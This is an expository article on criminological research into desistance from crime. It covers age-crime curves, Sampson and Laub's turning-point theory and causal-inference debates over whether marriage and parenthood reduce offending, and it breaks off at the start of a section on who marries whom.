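# Desistance from crime: new relationships, work and the break with old networks

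## What desistance is and how its causes are studied

Desistance from crime is the process by which a person who has offended repeatedly stops and does not start again. Most offenders eventually stop. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed as early as 1831 that crime falls sharply after the late twenties, but for most of the next century and a half criminologists studied why people start. The word took on its present meaning only in the 1970s, according to *But What Does It Mean?* (Rocque, 2021), a review for the US National Institute of Justice. Laub and Sampson (2001) recall in *Understanding Desistance from Crime* that a journal editor once asked them to remove it from a paper, saying it was not a word.

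The proposed causes are mostly ordinary events of adult life: getting older, marrying, having children, finding steady work, joining the army, losing touch with old friends, moving away, and coming to see oneself differently. Many of them tend to go together with less crime, but it is hard to tell which came first. A man who marries and stops stealing may have stopped because he married, or he may have married because he was already settling down. To find out, researchers first need a way to tell that he has stopped.

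### Telling when someone has stopped

Laub and Sampson distinguish termination, the point at which offending ends, from desistance, the process that leads to that end and sustains it. They compare desistance to the breakdown of a marriage. A court grants the divorce on a particular day, but the couple began separating long before and continue to separate afterwards. Recidivism means reoffending. In practice, researchers measure it by counting rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison within a set period, often one to three years.

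An invented example shows how much recidivism, termination and desistance can differ. At 19 Frank breaks into about twenty houses a year. He goes to prison, gets out at 22, and at 23 the police arrest him for another burglary, for which he gets probation. He then slows down, committing ten thefts at 24, three at 26 and one at 28, when he takes a coat from a shop and nobody reports it. He never steals again. A study of recidivism in the three years after his release would count Frank as a failure because of the arrest at 23. Termination came at 28, although a researcher with only police files would put it at 23. Desistance began at about 24 and continued well past 28, because it includes the years without offending as well as the years of slowing down. A study that tracked his arrests from 24 to 27 would record a success, although he was still stealing.

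In *Understanding Desistance*, Weaver reports that two other criminologists, Shadd Maruna and Stephen Farrall, object to Laub and Sampson's definition because it does not separate desistance from its causes. The objection seems fair, because if desistance is whatever makes people stop, it is hard even to state the claim that marriage causes desistance. Weaver prefers the terms of Briege Nugent and Marguerite Schinkel, who distinguish act-desistance (no offending), identity desistance (the person no longer thinks of himself as an offender) and relational desistance (other people recognise the change). Rocque defines desistance as a decline in criminality, the underlying risk of antisocial conduct. By this definition, Frank at 25 is already desisting while he still steals. That captures something real about Frank, but nobody can observe criminality directly, and nearly all researchers end up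 counting offences.

Estimates of how many offenders desist depend heavily on the source of the data. LeBlanc and Fréchette (1989), whose results Laub and Sampson cite, found that 62 per cent of their official delinquents had desisted according to official records, while 11 per cent had done so by age thirty according to the men's own accounts. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. Rocque describes work in which Shawn Bushway and colleagues applied two definitions of desistance to one data set. Counting everyone who had offended before 18 and not after, they found that 27.6 per cent of the sample had desisted. They got 8.4 per cent when they looked for a group whose offending rose and then fell away over time. The two methods agreed in only 4.8 per cent of cases.

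Recidivism rates also depend on whether researchers count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people released from prison in 34 states in 2012. Within five years, police had rearrested 70.8 per cent of them, courts had reconvicted 54.4 per cent, and 45.8 per cent had returned to prison, according to the National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022).

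Official records leave out crimes that go unreported or unsolved. They reflect policing as well as conduct, so if two people do the same thing, the one who lives where there are more patrols is more likely to get a record. This matters when studying causes, because a man who starts getting drunk at home instead of in the street after he marries may be arrested less often even though he has changed little.

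Asking people directly about their offending helps, though they forget, conceal and sometimes boast. Researchers must also decide which offences to count. David Farrington and colleagues compared self-reports with convictions in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which began following 411 working-class boys in 1961. In Rocque's account, the average age at desistance was 35 by self-report and 25 by convictions. When they left out fraud and theft from work, the average fell to 19.5 by self-report and 23.4 by convictions. Those two offences accounted for much of the men's apparent persistence into their thirties.

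Weaver notes that, strictly, only death can confirm that someone has stopped offending. George Vaillant's research on alcohol dependence illustrates the risk of judging too early: 45 per cent of patients relapsed after two years of abstinence, but only 9 per cent after five. For studies of crime, Rocque recommends a follow-up of at least nine or ten years, which few achieve. By then, the risk of a new offence has fallen to about that of people with no convictions.

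### The Gluecks' boys

The best-known long follow-up study exists because of a chance find. In 1986 John Laub was at the Harvard Law School Library, researching the lives of Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple who had studied delinquents there decades earlier. When he asked an archivist what had become of their data, she took him to the sub-basement. By Laub's account, he found 55 boxes of files there on 500 delinquent boys from reform schools.

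The Gluecks had begun the study in 1940. They matched each of the 500 delinquents, aged ten to seventeen, with a Boston boy of similar age, ethnicity and IQ who also came from a poor neighbourhood but had no record of delinquency. They collected information on both groups at about 14, 25 and 32. The boxes held psychiatric assessments, intelligence tests, physical examinations, interviews with teachers and neighbours, and notes on the state of the boys' homes, including whether the screens were falling off the doors.

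Laub and Sampson (1988), in *Unraveling Families and Delinquency*, judged the Gluecks' design strong but their analysis often weak. Between 1987 and 1993 they rebuilt the data on computer and reanalysed them. Later they traced the delinquents to about age 70 through criminal and death records and interviewed 52 of them. They chose some who had stopped offending, some who had continued and some who had offended on and off.

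The computerised criminal histories in Laub and Sampson's data come only from official records, according to the archive entry, so they understate offending by men like Frank. The thousand subjects were all male, as were the Cambridge sample and 89 per cent of the prisoners in the 2012 release cohort. Findings from such samples may not apply to women. The review *Does marriage reduce crime?*, for example, found more consistent results among men. The Glueck men also came of age in a post-war economy with plenty of jobs for people without a school diploma.

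### The age-graded theory

Sampson and Laub used these files to develop an age-graded theory of informal social control, which is restraint that comes from family, employers and other people close to a person rather than from police and courts. According to the theory, people are more likely to offend when their bond to society is weak, and the ties that matter change with age. *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime* (Sampson and Laub, 2005) lists parents' supervision, warmth and consistent discipline in childhood, then school and friends in adolescence, then marriage, work and military service in adulthood.

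Delinquency tends to create the conditions for more crime. A delinquent boy goes to an institution, which makes him harder to employ, and without a job he has less to lose from committing another burglary. Sampson and Laub call this cumulative disadvantage. An event in adult life that breaks this sequence is a turning point. In *Turning Points in the Life Course*, Laub and Sampson (1993) emphasize the quality and strength of the social tie rather than the event alone, so a job that a man dislikes and expects to lose soon should do little to help him stop offending.

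In the later interviews the men described their own turning points, and filled in calendars of their lives so that the researchers could get the sequence right. They named wives, military service, reform school, work and moving house. Sampson and Laub concluded that such changes do four things, to varying degrees:

1. They cut off the past. A man in an army camp cannot easily spend the evening with the friends he used to steal with.
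2. They bring supervision, along with support and a chance to grow. A wife notices how much he drinks; a foreman notices when he is late, and may also teach him a trade.
3. They restructure daily routines. Someone who starts work at six has fewer empty nights.
4. They allow a new identity. He can come to think of himself as a husband and a provider.

Supervision and routine should lapse when the marriage or job that provided them ends, whereas a new identity might survive a divorce. Sampson and Laub used to treat marriage as a single event, but now treat it as a state that men enter, leave and often enter again. Studying offending after a tie breaks should therefore help distinguish the mechanisms, though a marriage usually supplies all four at once. The interviews alone cannot separate them, because a man of seventy may well credit his wife with a change he had half decided on before he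 met her.

In the Glueck data, steady work and attachment to a spouse were associated with less adult crime, among delinquents and non-delinquents alike. Childhood risk was a poor predictor of when a delinquent would stop offending. Those with the worst early risk scores committed their last recorded offence at 38.7 on average and the rest at 37.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This finding fits the theory that adult circumstances affect when people stop, but it fits equally well the theory that people stop simply because they get older.

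### The comparison nobody can make

Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi are the best-known critics of the turning-point idea. In their view, a stable trait, self-control, governs both whether a man offends and whether he marries and keeps a job. Marriage would then reflect his self-control rather than cause him to stop offending. This selection effect is hard to rule out because nobody can observe the same man both married and unmarried at the same time.

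The effect of marriage on a man's offending over some period is Y(m) − Y(u), where Y(m) is the number of crimes he would commit if married and Y(u) is the number he would commit if unmarried. Researchers can observe only one of these numbers for any given man and period.

Other men do not simply fill the gap. Suppose that in some town the married men average one crime a decade and the unmarried men three, so that marriage appears to prevent two. But suppose also that steadier men find wives more easily, and that the men who married would have averaged only two had they stayed single. Then:

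observed difference = effect of marriage on those who married + selection effect

(1 − 3) = (1 − 2) + (2 − 3)

Half the apparent benefit of marriage may already be there before the wedding. To measure the effect of marriage itself, researchers need to know how much the same people would have offended had they not married. No data set contains that number, and research designs in this field are different ways of estimating it.

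The traditional way to estimate marriage's effect on crime is to match married men with unmarried men who had similar records, IQs and upbringings, or to adjust for those differences statistically. This accounts only for differences that researchers measured. Sampson and Laub also point out that if marriage reduces crime partly by reducing drinking, a researcher who adjusts for drinking measured after the wedding will underestimate marriage's effect.

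Within-individual comparison uses each man as his own control, setting his married years against his single ones:

crimes in a given year = the man's own baseline + effect of being married that year + effect of his age + everything else

A man's own baseline accounts for whatever stays constant about him, including unmeasured traits such as temperament. So the simple version of the critics' argument, that men who marry were already less inclined to crime, no longer applies. *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (Sampson, Laub and Wimer, 2006) took a similar approach with 475 of the Glueck men up to age 32 and 52 of them up to age 70, and found less crime in the married years.

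A harder version of the problem remains when a person changes shortly before marrying. Suppose Frank gets tired of prison at 26, gives up drink, and a few months later meets the person he marries. His resolve is separate from the marriage, but the two come so close together that its effect is attributed to the marriage. Bjerk, in *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*, calls this dynamic selection. Using survey data on young Americans, he shows that the resulting bias can be quite large in studies of crime, and that a more elaborate method, which weights people by their chance of marrying, may make it worse.

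Event-timing studies examine whether offending falls before or after an event such as marriage. Researchers align everyone's records by the date of the event and compare the months on either side. A sudden drop at that date is good evidence that the event mattered, because thousands of people are unlikely to have independently resolved to change at the same point relative to it. In *Family Formation and Crime*, mothers' arrests fell steeply in the first months of pregnancy, while marriage came at the end of a long, gradual decline. The gradual decline is harder to interpret. The relationship could have caused it, since courtship comes before a wedding and, on Sampson and Laub's theory, a bond may take years to strengthen.

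In a natural experiment, an outside event changes a man's circumstances, rather than his own choice. A draft lottery calls up men born on some dates and not others, and a hurricane destroys only some released prisoners' old neighbourhoods. Neither event depends on how determined a man is to go straight. But such events seldom change only one thing. A hurricane that forces a man to move may also cost him his job and scatter his family, so the researcher has to argue that the move is what mattered. The estimate also applies only to people whose behaviour the event changed, so a draft lottery can't show how military service affects men who would have volunteered anyway. Marriage is not assigned by lottery, and none of the 58 studies in *Does marriage reduce crime?* provided direct evidence of cause in this counterfactual sense.

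In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns people to groups by chance. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything, including their resolve to stop offending, so the control group's crime rate can be used to estimate what the other group's would have been without the programme. This is the best design available for judging a programme. However, researchers cannot assign anyone a spouse, a child or a new sense of self, and a trial measures the effect of being offered a programme rather than the effect of taking part. If half the men offered a job never turn up, the trial understates the effect of working on those who do. Comparing only the men who turned up with the whole control group would reintroduce selection bias.

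A trial that finds no effect is also open to interpretation. If commitment to the job is what restrains people, a temporary placement may be too weak a tie, and the result would not count against the age-graded theory. That reply is reasonable once or twice, but if the theory's defenders used it every time, no result could count against the theory. They therefore need to specify, before the trial starts, what kind of job would be a strong enough tie.

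## Ageing out of crime as a rival explanation

Offending rises steeply in adolescence, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then falls for the rest of life. Criminologists call this pattern the age-crime curve. Matthews and Minton (2017) report in *Rethinking one of criminology's 'brute facts'* that in 1989 Scottish courts recorded 1,043 convictions per 10,000 men aged 17 and 310 per 10,000 men aged 30. Women's rates were much lower but also fell, from 116 at 17 to 51 at 30.

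People tend to marry, have children and settle into jobs at the ages when offending is falling anyway. Marriage and work may therefore have no effect on desistance, contrary to theories that treat them as turning points.

### Age as a direct cause

In 1983, Hirschi and Gottfredson argued that the age-crime curve has the same shape in every period, place and social group, and that no known social factor explains it. In their view, age itself reduces crime, presumably through biological maturation. In *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality* (1986), they criticised earlier writers for thinking that young men give up crime because they acquire jobs, girlfriends, homes and children. They thought that a person's criminality, or tendency to commit crimes, probably stays the same, while the number of crimes he commits falls because of biological changes that come with age. If desistance is a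 decline in criminality, as Rocque defines it, then on this theory people stop committing crimes without ever desisting.

One simple way to write the theory is:

crimes at a given age = the person's criminality × an age factor that is the same for everyone

Frank, the invented burglar, committed about twenty offences at 19 and ten at 24. If a less criminal neighbour committed two at 19, the formula predicts one at 24. The formula doesn't include marriage, yet a survey would still show less crime among married people, partly through the selection effect and partly because married people tend to be older.

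Tittle and Grasmick (1997), in *Criminal Behavior and Age*, divide the theory into three claims: that the age-crime curve is invariant, that social science cannot explain it, and that age does not interact with other causes of crime, so whatever makes one person more criminal than another does so at every age. Refuting one claim would not necessarily refute the others. If assaults peaked at 45 in some country, the curve would not be invariant, but age might still affect crime there in a way that jobs or marriages could not explain.

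### Moffitt's two kinds of offender

The psychologist Terrie Moffitt rejects the idea that age affects all offenders alike. In 1993 she divided them into two groups, which Steinberg, Cauffman and Monahan describe in *Psychosocial Maturity and Desistance From Crime* (2015). Adolescence-limited offenders, who make up 90 per cent or more in most accounts, break the law to feel grown up and because their friends do it. Once they are grown up, the motive disappears. Life-course-persistent offenders have early neurological and cognitive deficits, which combine with a bad environment to produce conduct problems in childhood and antisocial behaviour for life. On this theory, the age-crime curve falls mainly because adolescence-limited offenders stop offending.

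If that is right, persistent offenders should be identifiable in childhood and should carry on long after the others stop. Sampson and Laub tested this on the Gluecks' 500 delinquents. They combined thirteen measures from before age 17, including verbal IQ, tantrums, aggressiveness and age at first arrest, and treated the fifth of the boys with the worst scores as the likely persisters. Up to age 70, these high-risk boys generally committed more offences than the rest, but offending in the two groups rose and fell together. Sampson and Laub also checked whether bad behaviour continued in a milder form after serious crime stopped, but minor offences such as gambling, vagrancy and failing to support one's children declined too.

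In a stricter test, they narrowed the high-risk group to the 4 per cent of boys who also came from the most troubled families. These boys committed more minor offences than the rest until about 15, but fewer in later life. The group included only about twenty men, so the reversal is weak evidence, but there is no sign of lifelong offenders.

Moffitt replied that she had never predicted a flat rate of offending. By "persistent" she meant that these people offend more than others of the same age, even while their own rate falls. Sampson and Laub accept that such people exist, but point out that criminologists already called them chronic offenders. With this reply, Moffitt keeps the theory but gives up its most distinctive prediction. She also objected that a proper test needs a sample of the general population. Sampson and Laub agree about the adolescence-limited group, since the Gluecks chose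 their delinquents for being serious and persistent.

The Boston data supported much of Hirschi and Gottfredson's argument. Sampson and Laub, who had criticised them for years, wrote that they now saw "the overwhelming power of age in predicting desistance". But the average curve describes few individual men. The men's last recorded offences came in their late thirties on average, with a standard deviation of more than 13 years, so stopping at 25 or 50 was not unusual. Childhood risk predicts the age of stopping so poorly that events in adulthood could explain much of the variation, though some of it must come from chance and patchy records.

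### Growing up

Saying that people age out of crime explains little without specifying what changes. Many psychologists think it is psychosocial maturity, which includes the ability to control impulses, think about the future and resist pressure from friends. The best evidence comes from the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix, aged 16 on average at the start, for seven years after a conviction, nearly always for a felony. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then annually, and reached about 90 per cent each time.

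Steinberg and colleagues analysed the males in the sample. The questionnaires asked, for example, whether they said the first thing that came into their heads, and whether they would keep working at a boring task if it would help them later. Maturity scores rose steadily until about 22 and then more slowly, and were still rising at 25. The participants also reported which of 22 kinds of offence they had committed, and the researchers sorted them into five groups:

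| Group | Share | Offending from 14 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37.2% | Low throughout |
| Moderate | 13.5% | Moderate throughout |
| Early desisters | 31.3% | High at first, then a rapid fall |
| Late desisters | 10.5% | High, with a peak at about 15 and a later fall |
| Persistent offenders | 7.5% | High throughout |

Even among teenagers with serious convictions, fewer than one in ten were still offending at a high rate in their mid-twenties. Those who desisted had also matured more than those who persisted.

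It is less clear whether maturity or desistance came first. At 16 the persistent offenders were about as mature as the late desisters, and the gap opened later, while the late desisters were giving up crime. Maturity may have helped them stop, or continued offending and time in custody may have slowed the others' development. Steinberg and colleagues think that both probably happened; 87 per cent of the whole sample spent some time in an institution during the study. Chen, Chiciu and Geleto (2026), in *Psychosocial maturity and institutional confinement from ages 15–22*, warn that a model which allows for only one direction of influence may exaggerate the effect. A young man who has stopped stealing may also describe himself as more self-controlled because he has stopped.

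A single measurement of maturity does little to predict which frequent offenders will stop. In *Trajectories of desistance and continuity in antisocial behavior following court adjudication* (2010), Mulvey, Steinberg and colleagues studied 1,119 male offenders over the first three years after adjudication. Neither maturity at the start, nor criminal history, nor delinquent friends effectively separated the frequent offenders who later stopped from those who continued.

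In *Age and the Explanation of Crime, Revisited*, Sweeten, Piquero and Steinberg (2013) used the same study to directly test the claim that social science cannot explain the curve. They measured how much of the link between age and crime disappeared when they took account of other changes in the participants' lives. Changes in gang membership, exposure to antisocial peers and other influences on learning accounted for 49 per cent of the link. Changes in how fair and legitimate participants thought the legal system was accounted for 3 per cent. All the changes they measured, including those in jobs, marriage and impulse control, together accounted for 69 per cent of the drop in crime between the ages of 15 and 25.

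This finding is a serious problem for Hirschi and Gottfredson's argument, but it doesn't refute it. "Account for" here means that the changes accompanied the drop in crime. A boy may lose his delinquent friends because he has stopped offending and no longer has much in common with them, or ageing may cause both. Nearly a third of the drop also remains unexplained.

### Telling ageing from turning points

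Ageing is gradual and happens to everyone, whereas people marry or find work on particular dates, at different ages, and some never do. Suppose two men each commit ten crimes a year at 24, and one of them marries at 25. If only age matters, their offending should decline at the same pace, but if marriage matters, the married man's should fall below the path he was already on. The same should be true of men who marry at 22 or at 35. If the marriage breaks up, the man's offending should rise again, or at least fall more slowly. Break-ups are especially informative because ageing never reverses, but they do not settle the matter, since heavy drinking may cause a man both to lose his wife and to return to crime.

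Sampson and Laub compared the Glueck men's married and unmarried years, holding age constant, and found that they committed less crime when married. They got similar results for steady work and military service. These results fit a view that combines both explanations, in which everyone offends less with age but some people's offending falls faster because of what happens to them.

The timing of desistance sometimes counts against turning points as its cause. The early desisters in the Pathways study were already offending less before they were 16. Hardly any boys are married or working full time at that age, so marriage and full-time work cannot have started the decline, though they might have helped to sustain it.

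If adult roles end offending, people who take them on later should offend for longer. Young Americans now enter adult roles later than they used to. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025) compares arrests from 1980 to 2019 to see whether the delay raised crime among people just past adolescence. Their offending was relatively low at the end of the period, and arrests still peaked in the late teens. This is evidence against a simple version of the turning-point theory. But other changes over those forty years could have lowered crime by more than later marriage raised it.

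### Does the curve stay the same?

Youth crime has fallen a long way. The United States had 16,700 juvenile arrests per 100,000 young people in 1996 and 2,891 in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025). In Scotland, Matthews and Minton found that between 1989 and 2011 the conviction rate fell by 63 per cent for 17-year-old men but rose by 21 per cent for 30-year-old men. The median age at which convicted men had offended rose from 23 to 29, although the peak age rose only from 17 to 18.

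Researchers disagree about how far the peak age for arrests in the United States has moved. Tuttle (2024), in *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?*, puts the peak for male arrests at 27 in 2019, up from about 18 in the past. *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) gives a peak of 32 for all arrests in 2024, though murder and robbery still peak near the traditional ages.

The curve for a single year can peak at 32 even if people offend less at 32 than they did at 18, because it mixes different birth cohorts, groups born at about the same time. For example, every hundred people born in 1990 might commit ten crimes a year at 18 and five at 32, while every hundred born in 2004 might commit four at 18 and two at 32. In 2022, the 32-year-olds would commit more crime than the 18-year-olds, five crimes per hundred people against four, although both cohorts slow down as they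 age. Tuttle found a similar pattern in real data. The familiar curve still appeared within birth cohorts, and a sudden fall in the share of offences committed by males aged 15 to 19 seems to explain the later peak.

Sampson's book *Marked by Time* (Harvard University Press, February 2026) examines differences between birth cohorts, using a study of more than 1,000 people from Chicago. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) uses the same study to compare people born between 1979 and 1988 with people born between 1994 and 1996. From age 17 to 24, the older group averaged 1.16 arrests each and the younger group 0.61. Differences in family background, poverty, self-control and childhood neighbourhood did not explain the gap, and adjusting for them increased the estimated effect of belonging to the older group.

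Part of the gap between cohorts reflects policing. In *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), Sampson told the Harvard Gazette that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70 per cent between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat. But the older cohorts were also about twice as likely to use guns, and Neil and colleagues got much the same results when they left out arrests solely for drugs.

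Within each cohort, children with low self-control were much more likely to be arrested later, as Gottfredson and Hirschi would expect. Yet children with high self-control in the older cohorts had the same arrest rate at 20 as children with low self-control in the youngest cohort. Self-control helps to predict who will offend more than their classmates, but is of little use in predicting how much they will offend. The Chicago results are less informative about when people stop, because Neil and colleagues fitted the same three arrest curves to everyone and estimated how many people in each cohort followed each one. They did not test whether the decline came earlier in some cohorts than in others.

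Moffitt's distinction may be more useful here than it was for the Boston men. Payne and Piquero, in *Developmental Criminology and the Crime Decline* (2020), compared two Australian cohorts born ten years apart. The younger cohort committed almost 50 per cent fewer offences, but the drop came disproportionately from low-rate or adolescence-limited offenders. The number of persistent offenders and their long-term pattern of offending hardly changed. If most teenage offenders are copying their friends, it makes sense that their numbers would rise and fall over time.

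Whether this evidence refutes Hirschi and Gottfredson depends on what they meant by "invariant", which Britt (1992) complains in *Constancy and change in the U.S. age distribution of crime* that they never defined. He distinguishes a curve whose parameters stay the same from one that keeps only its mathematical form. The parameters clearly change. Hirschi and Gottfredson knew about some variation in 1983 and thought it unimportant, but a 63 per cent fall among 17-year-olds is hard to call unimportant. The looser claim, that offending rises to an early peak and then declines, holds up fairly well within recent American cohorts. The cohort differences also don't show that turning points work, since many of the teenagers who account for the fall may never have started offending.

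Data from South Korea are harder to reconcile with even the looser claim. Lu (2024), in *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019*, found that theft there peaks at 15 to 19, as in the West. But in 2010–14 arrest rates for assault, homicide and fraud all peaked at 45 to 49, and had not fallen to half their peak by 55. Most of the Korean curves still differed sharply from Western ones after Lu adjusted for period and cohort. A purely biological decline in crime should not start thirty years later in Korea. The Korean figures also fit poorly with the turning-point theory, since by 45 most people there have presumably had a job and a family for years.

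## Marriage and parenthood

Most studies find that people commit less crime when they are married, and criminologists have generally concluded that marriage helps them stop, mainly by comparing married years with single years. Later studies used records to follow large numbers of people year by year or month by month, and found that offending falls before the wedding and doesn't keep falling after it. There is better evidence that parenthood helps people stop. Arrests drop at about the time a couple learn that they are expecting their first child, and arrests for most offences stay lower for at least three years.

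### The case for marriage

*Trajectories of Change in Criminal Offending* (Laub, Nagin and Sampson, 1998) compares forming a social bond to making an investment. A couple puts time and effort into a marriage a little at a time, so the husband has a bit more to lose each year, and his offending should decline gradually rather than stop as soon as he marries. This decline should depend on the quality of the marriage, because a husband in a bad one has little to lose.

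Laub and colleagues tested this on the Glueck delinquents' convictions up to age 32. Lyngstad and Skardhamar (2013), in *Understanding the Marriage Effect*, later averaged the results for good and bad marriages. Convictions dipped slightly in the two years before the wedding, though this could be chance. They rose in the year of the wedding and then fell over the next three years, as one would expect if the bond strengthens with time.

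Three years is a short time to observe how investment in a marriage grows, however. The quality of a marriage is also hard to treat as a cause of desistance, because a man who has stopped drinking and stealing is easier to live with. Studies that measure attachment between spouses tend to find particularly strong links with desistance, but they would find these links whether attachment or desistance came first.

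The most influential estimate comes from *Does marriage reduce crime?*, the 2006 study by Sampson, Laub and Wimer. They found that the men committed about 35 per cent less crime when married, both up to age 32 and in the smaller group followed to age 70. Sampson and colleagues call this a reduction in the odds of crime. But as Bjerk describes the model, it estimates how many crimes a man commits in a given period, which would make the 35 per cent a difference in rates. The distinction matters most for frequent offenders. Cutting the odds by 35 per cent lowers a one in ten chance of offending in a year by about a third, but an even chance by only about a fifth.

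### How the weighting works

To get this figure, Sampson, Laub and Wimer used inverse probability of treatment weighting. Medical researchers use the method to judge drugs that doctors prescribed as they saw fit, rather than at random. Here the "treatment" is being married. The full method uses a man's whole marital history, but a single year is enough to show the idea:

1. Estimate the probability that a man would be married that year, given everything the records show about him up to then. The 2006 study used his IQ, his upbringing, his age at first arrest, and his earlier crimes, jobs, children and time in custody, among other things.
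2. Take the probability of the status he actually had. If he had a 20 per cent chance of being married, this is 0.2 if he did marry and 0.8 if he didn't.
3. Divide one by that probability to get his weight, which is 5 if he is married and 1.25 if he is single.
4. Compare the married with the single, counting each man according to his weight.

Suppose a town has 200 men, half of them with steady jobs, and marriage prevents exactly one crime a year for each man who marries.

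| | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 80 men, 1 crime each | 20 men, 2 crimes each |
| No steady job | 20 men, 5 crimes each | 80 men, 6 crimes each |

The married men average 1.8 crimes and the single men 5.2, so marriage appears to prevent 3.4 crimes. Most of that difference exists because men with jobs are more likely to marry. With the weights, the 80 married men with jobs count as 100 (80 × 1.25), and so do the 20 married men without jobs (20 × 5). The weights balance the single men in the same way. The weighted averages are 3 crimes for the married men and 4 for the single men, which gives the correct difference of one crime.

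The method gives the correct answer here because a job is the only thing that affects both marriage and crime, and the researcher has recorded it. In general, the researcher must assume that, among men with the same recorded past, nothing that influences who marries in a given year also affects crime. Statisticians call this assumption sequential ignorability. Frank's case would violate it because he gave up drinking shortly before he met the person he married. A burglar with an identical file who still drinks is less likely to marry and less likely to stop stealing, and weights based on their files cannot account for this difference.

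Bjerk argues that weighting can even make this problem worse. In the example, each married man without a job counts four times as much as a married man with one. A man with a good job and a long-term girlfriend might marry for a trivial reason unrelated to crime. An unemployed offender probably needs a bigger change in his life before he marries, and that change is likely to affect his offending too. So the method gives the most weight to the marriages in which selection may be strongest.

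Bjerk tested how large such a bias could be by applying the same methods to smoking, which he reasoned was unlikely to make anyone commit crimes. He used five annual surveys of 2,896 young American men. The unweighted model estimated that men committed 2.4 times as many crimes in the years when they smoked, and the weighted model estimated 4.4 times as many. Weighting also strengthened the apparent effect of marriage, from 67 per cent fewer crimes to 75 per cent fewer.

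Smoking might lead indirectly to some crime, for example by introducing a teenager to people who sell drugs, but it is hard to believe that it quadruples crime. Bjerk's test shows that these methods can produce a large effect where there is probably none, though it doesn't show that marriage has no effect. He concedes that better information on changes in men's lives would reduce the bias, but few surveys record when someone decided to change how he lives.

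### Before the wedding

A comparison of married and single years has a simpler weakness, which is that it ignores the order of events within each period. Suppose a group of men commit the following number of crimes each, on average, in the years around their weddings:

| Years from wedding | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes per man | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

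The men average 6 crimes a year before the wedding and 2.6 after it, but their offending stopped falling when they married and then rose slightly. A researcher who compares the two averages will conclude that marriage cut crime by 57 per cent. Comparing each man's offending before and after his wedding doesn't correct this error, since every man could follow the same path. Adjusting for age corrects only part of it if these men's offending was falling faster than that of others their age.

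Lyngstad and Skardhamar used Norwegian registers to follow 120,821 men who married for the first time between 1995 and 2001, from up to five years before the wedding to up to five years after. Five years before the wedding, the men's odds of committing at least one offence in a year were 67 per cent higher than in the year they married. The odds fell every year until the wedding and then rose slowly. Five years after the wedding, they were 12 per cent above their low point, and the odds of committing a serious crime were 26 per cent above theirs.

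They then repeated the analysis on the same men, but replaced the separate years with a single variable for whether a man was married. This time marriage appeared to reduce the odds of offending by 22 per cent, much as in earlier studies.

Lyngstad and Skardhamar suspect that men with disorderly lives tend to marry during a calm period, partly because few women would marry them during a bad one, and that some later slip back into disorder. Ageing must also account for some of the decline before the wedding, because the model adjusts for a man's age when he married but not for his ageing during the study. Ageing can't explain why offending rose after the wedding. But the study has no comparison group, so the same men might have offended even more had they stayed single. Most of them had no recorded offences, and persistent offenders may show a different pattern.

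American data show a similar pattern. In *Family Formation and Crime*, Maxim Massenkoff and Evan Rose linked records of arrests, births and marriages in Washington State. They compared couples who married with people of the same age who would marry a few years later. Arrests of both men and women fell by about half in the three years before the wedding and were flat after it. The sample includes only couples who had a child together at some point.

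Many people also seem to see marriage as something to do once their lives are stable. Massenkoff and Rose cite Kathryn Edin and Maria Kefalas's interviews with poor mothers, one of whom would marry only once she had a house, a car and secure finances.

Skardhamar and Lyngstad also co-wrote the 2015 review of 58 studies, which has the same title, *Does marriage reduce crime?* It concludes that researchers have overstated the effect of marriage. Only a few of the 58 studies examined whether marriage or desistance came first, and in some of those desistance did. The review also found mixed and insufficient evidence for the mechanisms by which marriage is supposed to reduce crime. The many studies that found an association therefore add little to the case for a causal effect, since most of them could not have detected a decline in crime that began before marriage.

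### Courtship and cohabitation

Defenders of the age-graded theory can reasonably reply that the relationship matters, rather than the legal marriage. Two of the Glueck men said that their turning point was meeting their wives. The wife of another, Leonard, told him before they married, "Your friends or me", which fits the criminologist Mark Warr's view that marriage works by separating men from delinquent friends. If bonds form during courtship, crime should fall then, as it did in Norway and Washington. Lyngstad and Skardhamar doubt that marriage itself is a turning point, but consider their results broadly consistent with Sampson and Laub's emphasis on social bonds.

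The Glueck men may also differ from later generations. Most of them married in the 1950s and early 1960s, when couples married young and seldom lived together first. By the 1990s, Norwegian couples commonly lived together and had children before marrying. In Finland, where couples also usually live together before marrying, Jukka Savolainen found in 2009 that moving in together was associated with less crime, but marriage was not.

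But people also choose to move in together, so this reply only moves the selection problem to an earlier date. A woman who disapproves of burglary may leave a boyfriend who keeps doing it, so that the men who move in with a girlfriend are those who were already changing. Researchers would need to know when each couple met and then check whether offending fell from that point, but the Norwegian registers record cohabitation only in special cases, mainly when a couple have children together. Without an independent date for the start of the relationship, defenders of this reply can always say that the bond began when the offending began to fall.

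The Washington data provide a partial test of whether a new relationship reduces crime. Most women have presumably known the father for a while before they become pregnant, so any such effect should make their arrests start falling before the pregnancy. Massenkoff and Rose looked for this decline among first-time mothers and found none. This is evidence against a courtship effect, at least for women, although some of these relationships may have been too short or casual to form much of a bond.

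The theory also predicts that bad marriages restrain men less than good ones. In Washington, men who divorced within five years of a child's birth and men who stayed married had similar trends in arrests before the birth, relative to their own earlier levels. After the birth, the men who would later divorce did noticeably worse. Laub and colleagues would expect this, but Massenkoff and Rose point out that losing a job could cause both the crime and the divorce.

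Bjerk suggests using American welfare reforms as a natural experiment, because they changed the financial penalties that low-income women faced for marrying, at different times in different states. If the reforms affected crime only through marriage, any difference in men's offending between states would show the effect of marriage. That assumption is doubtful, since welfare reform also changes how much money poor families have.

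### Who marries whom

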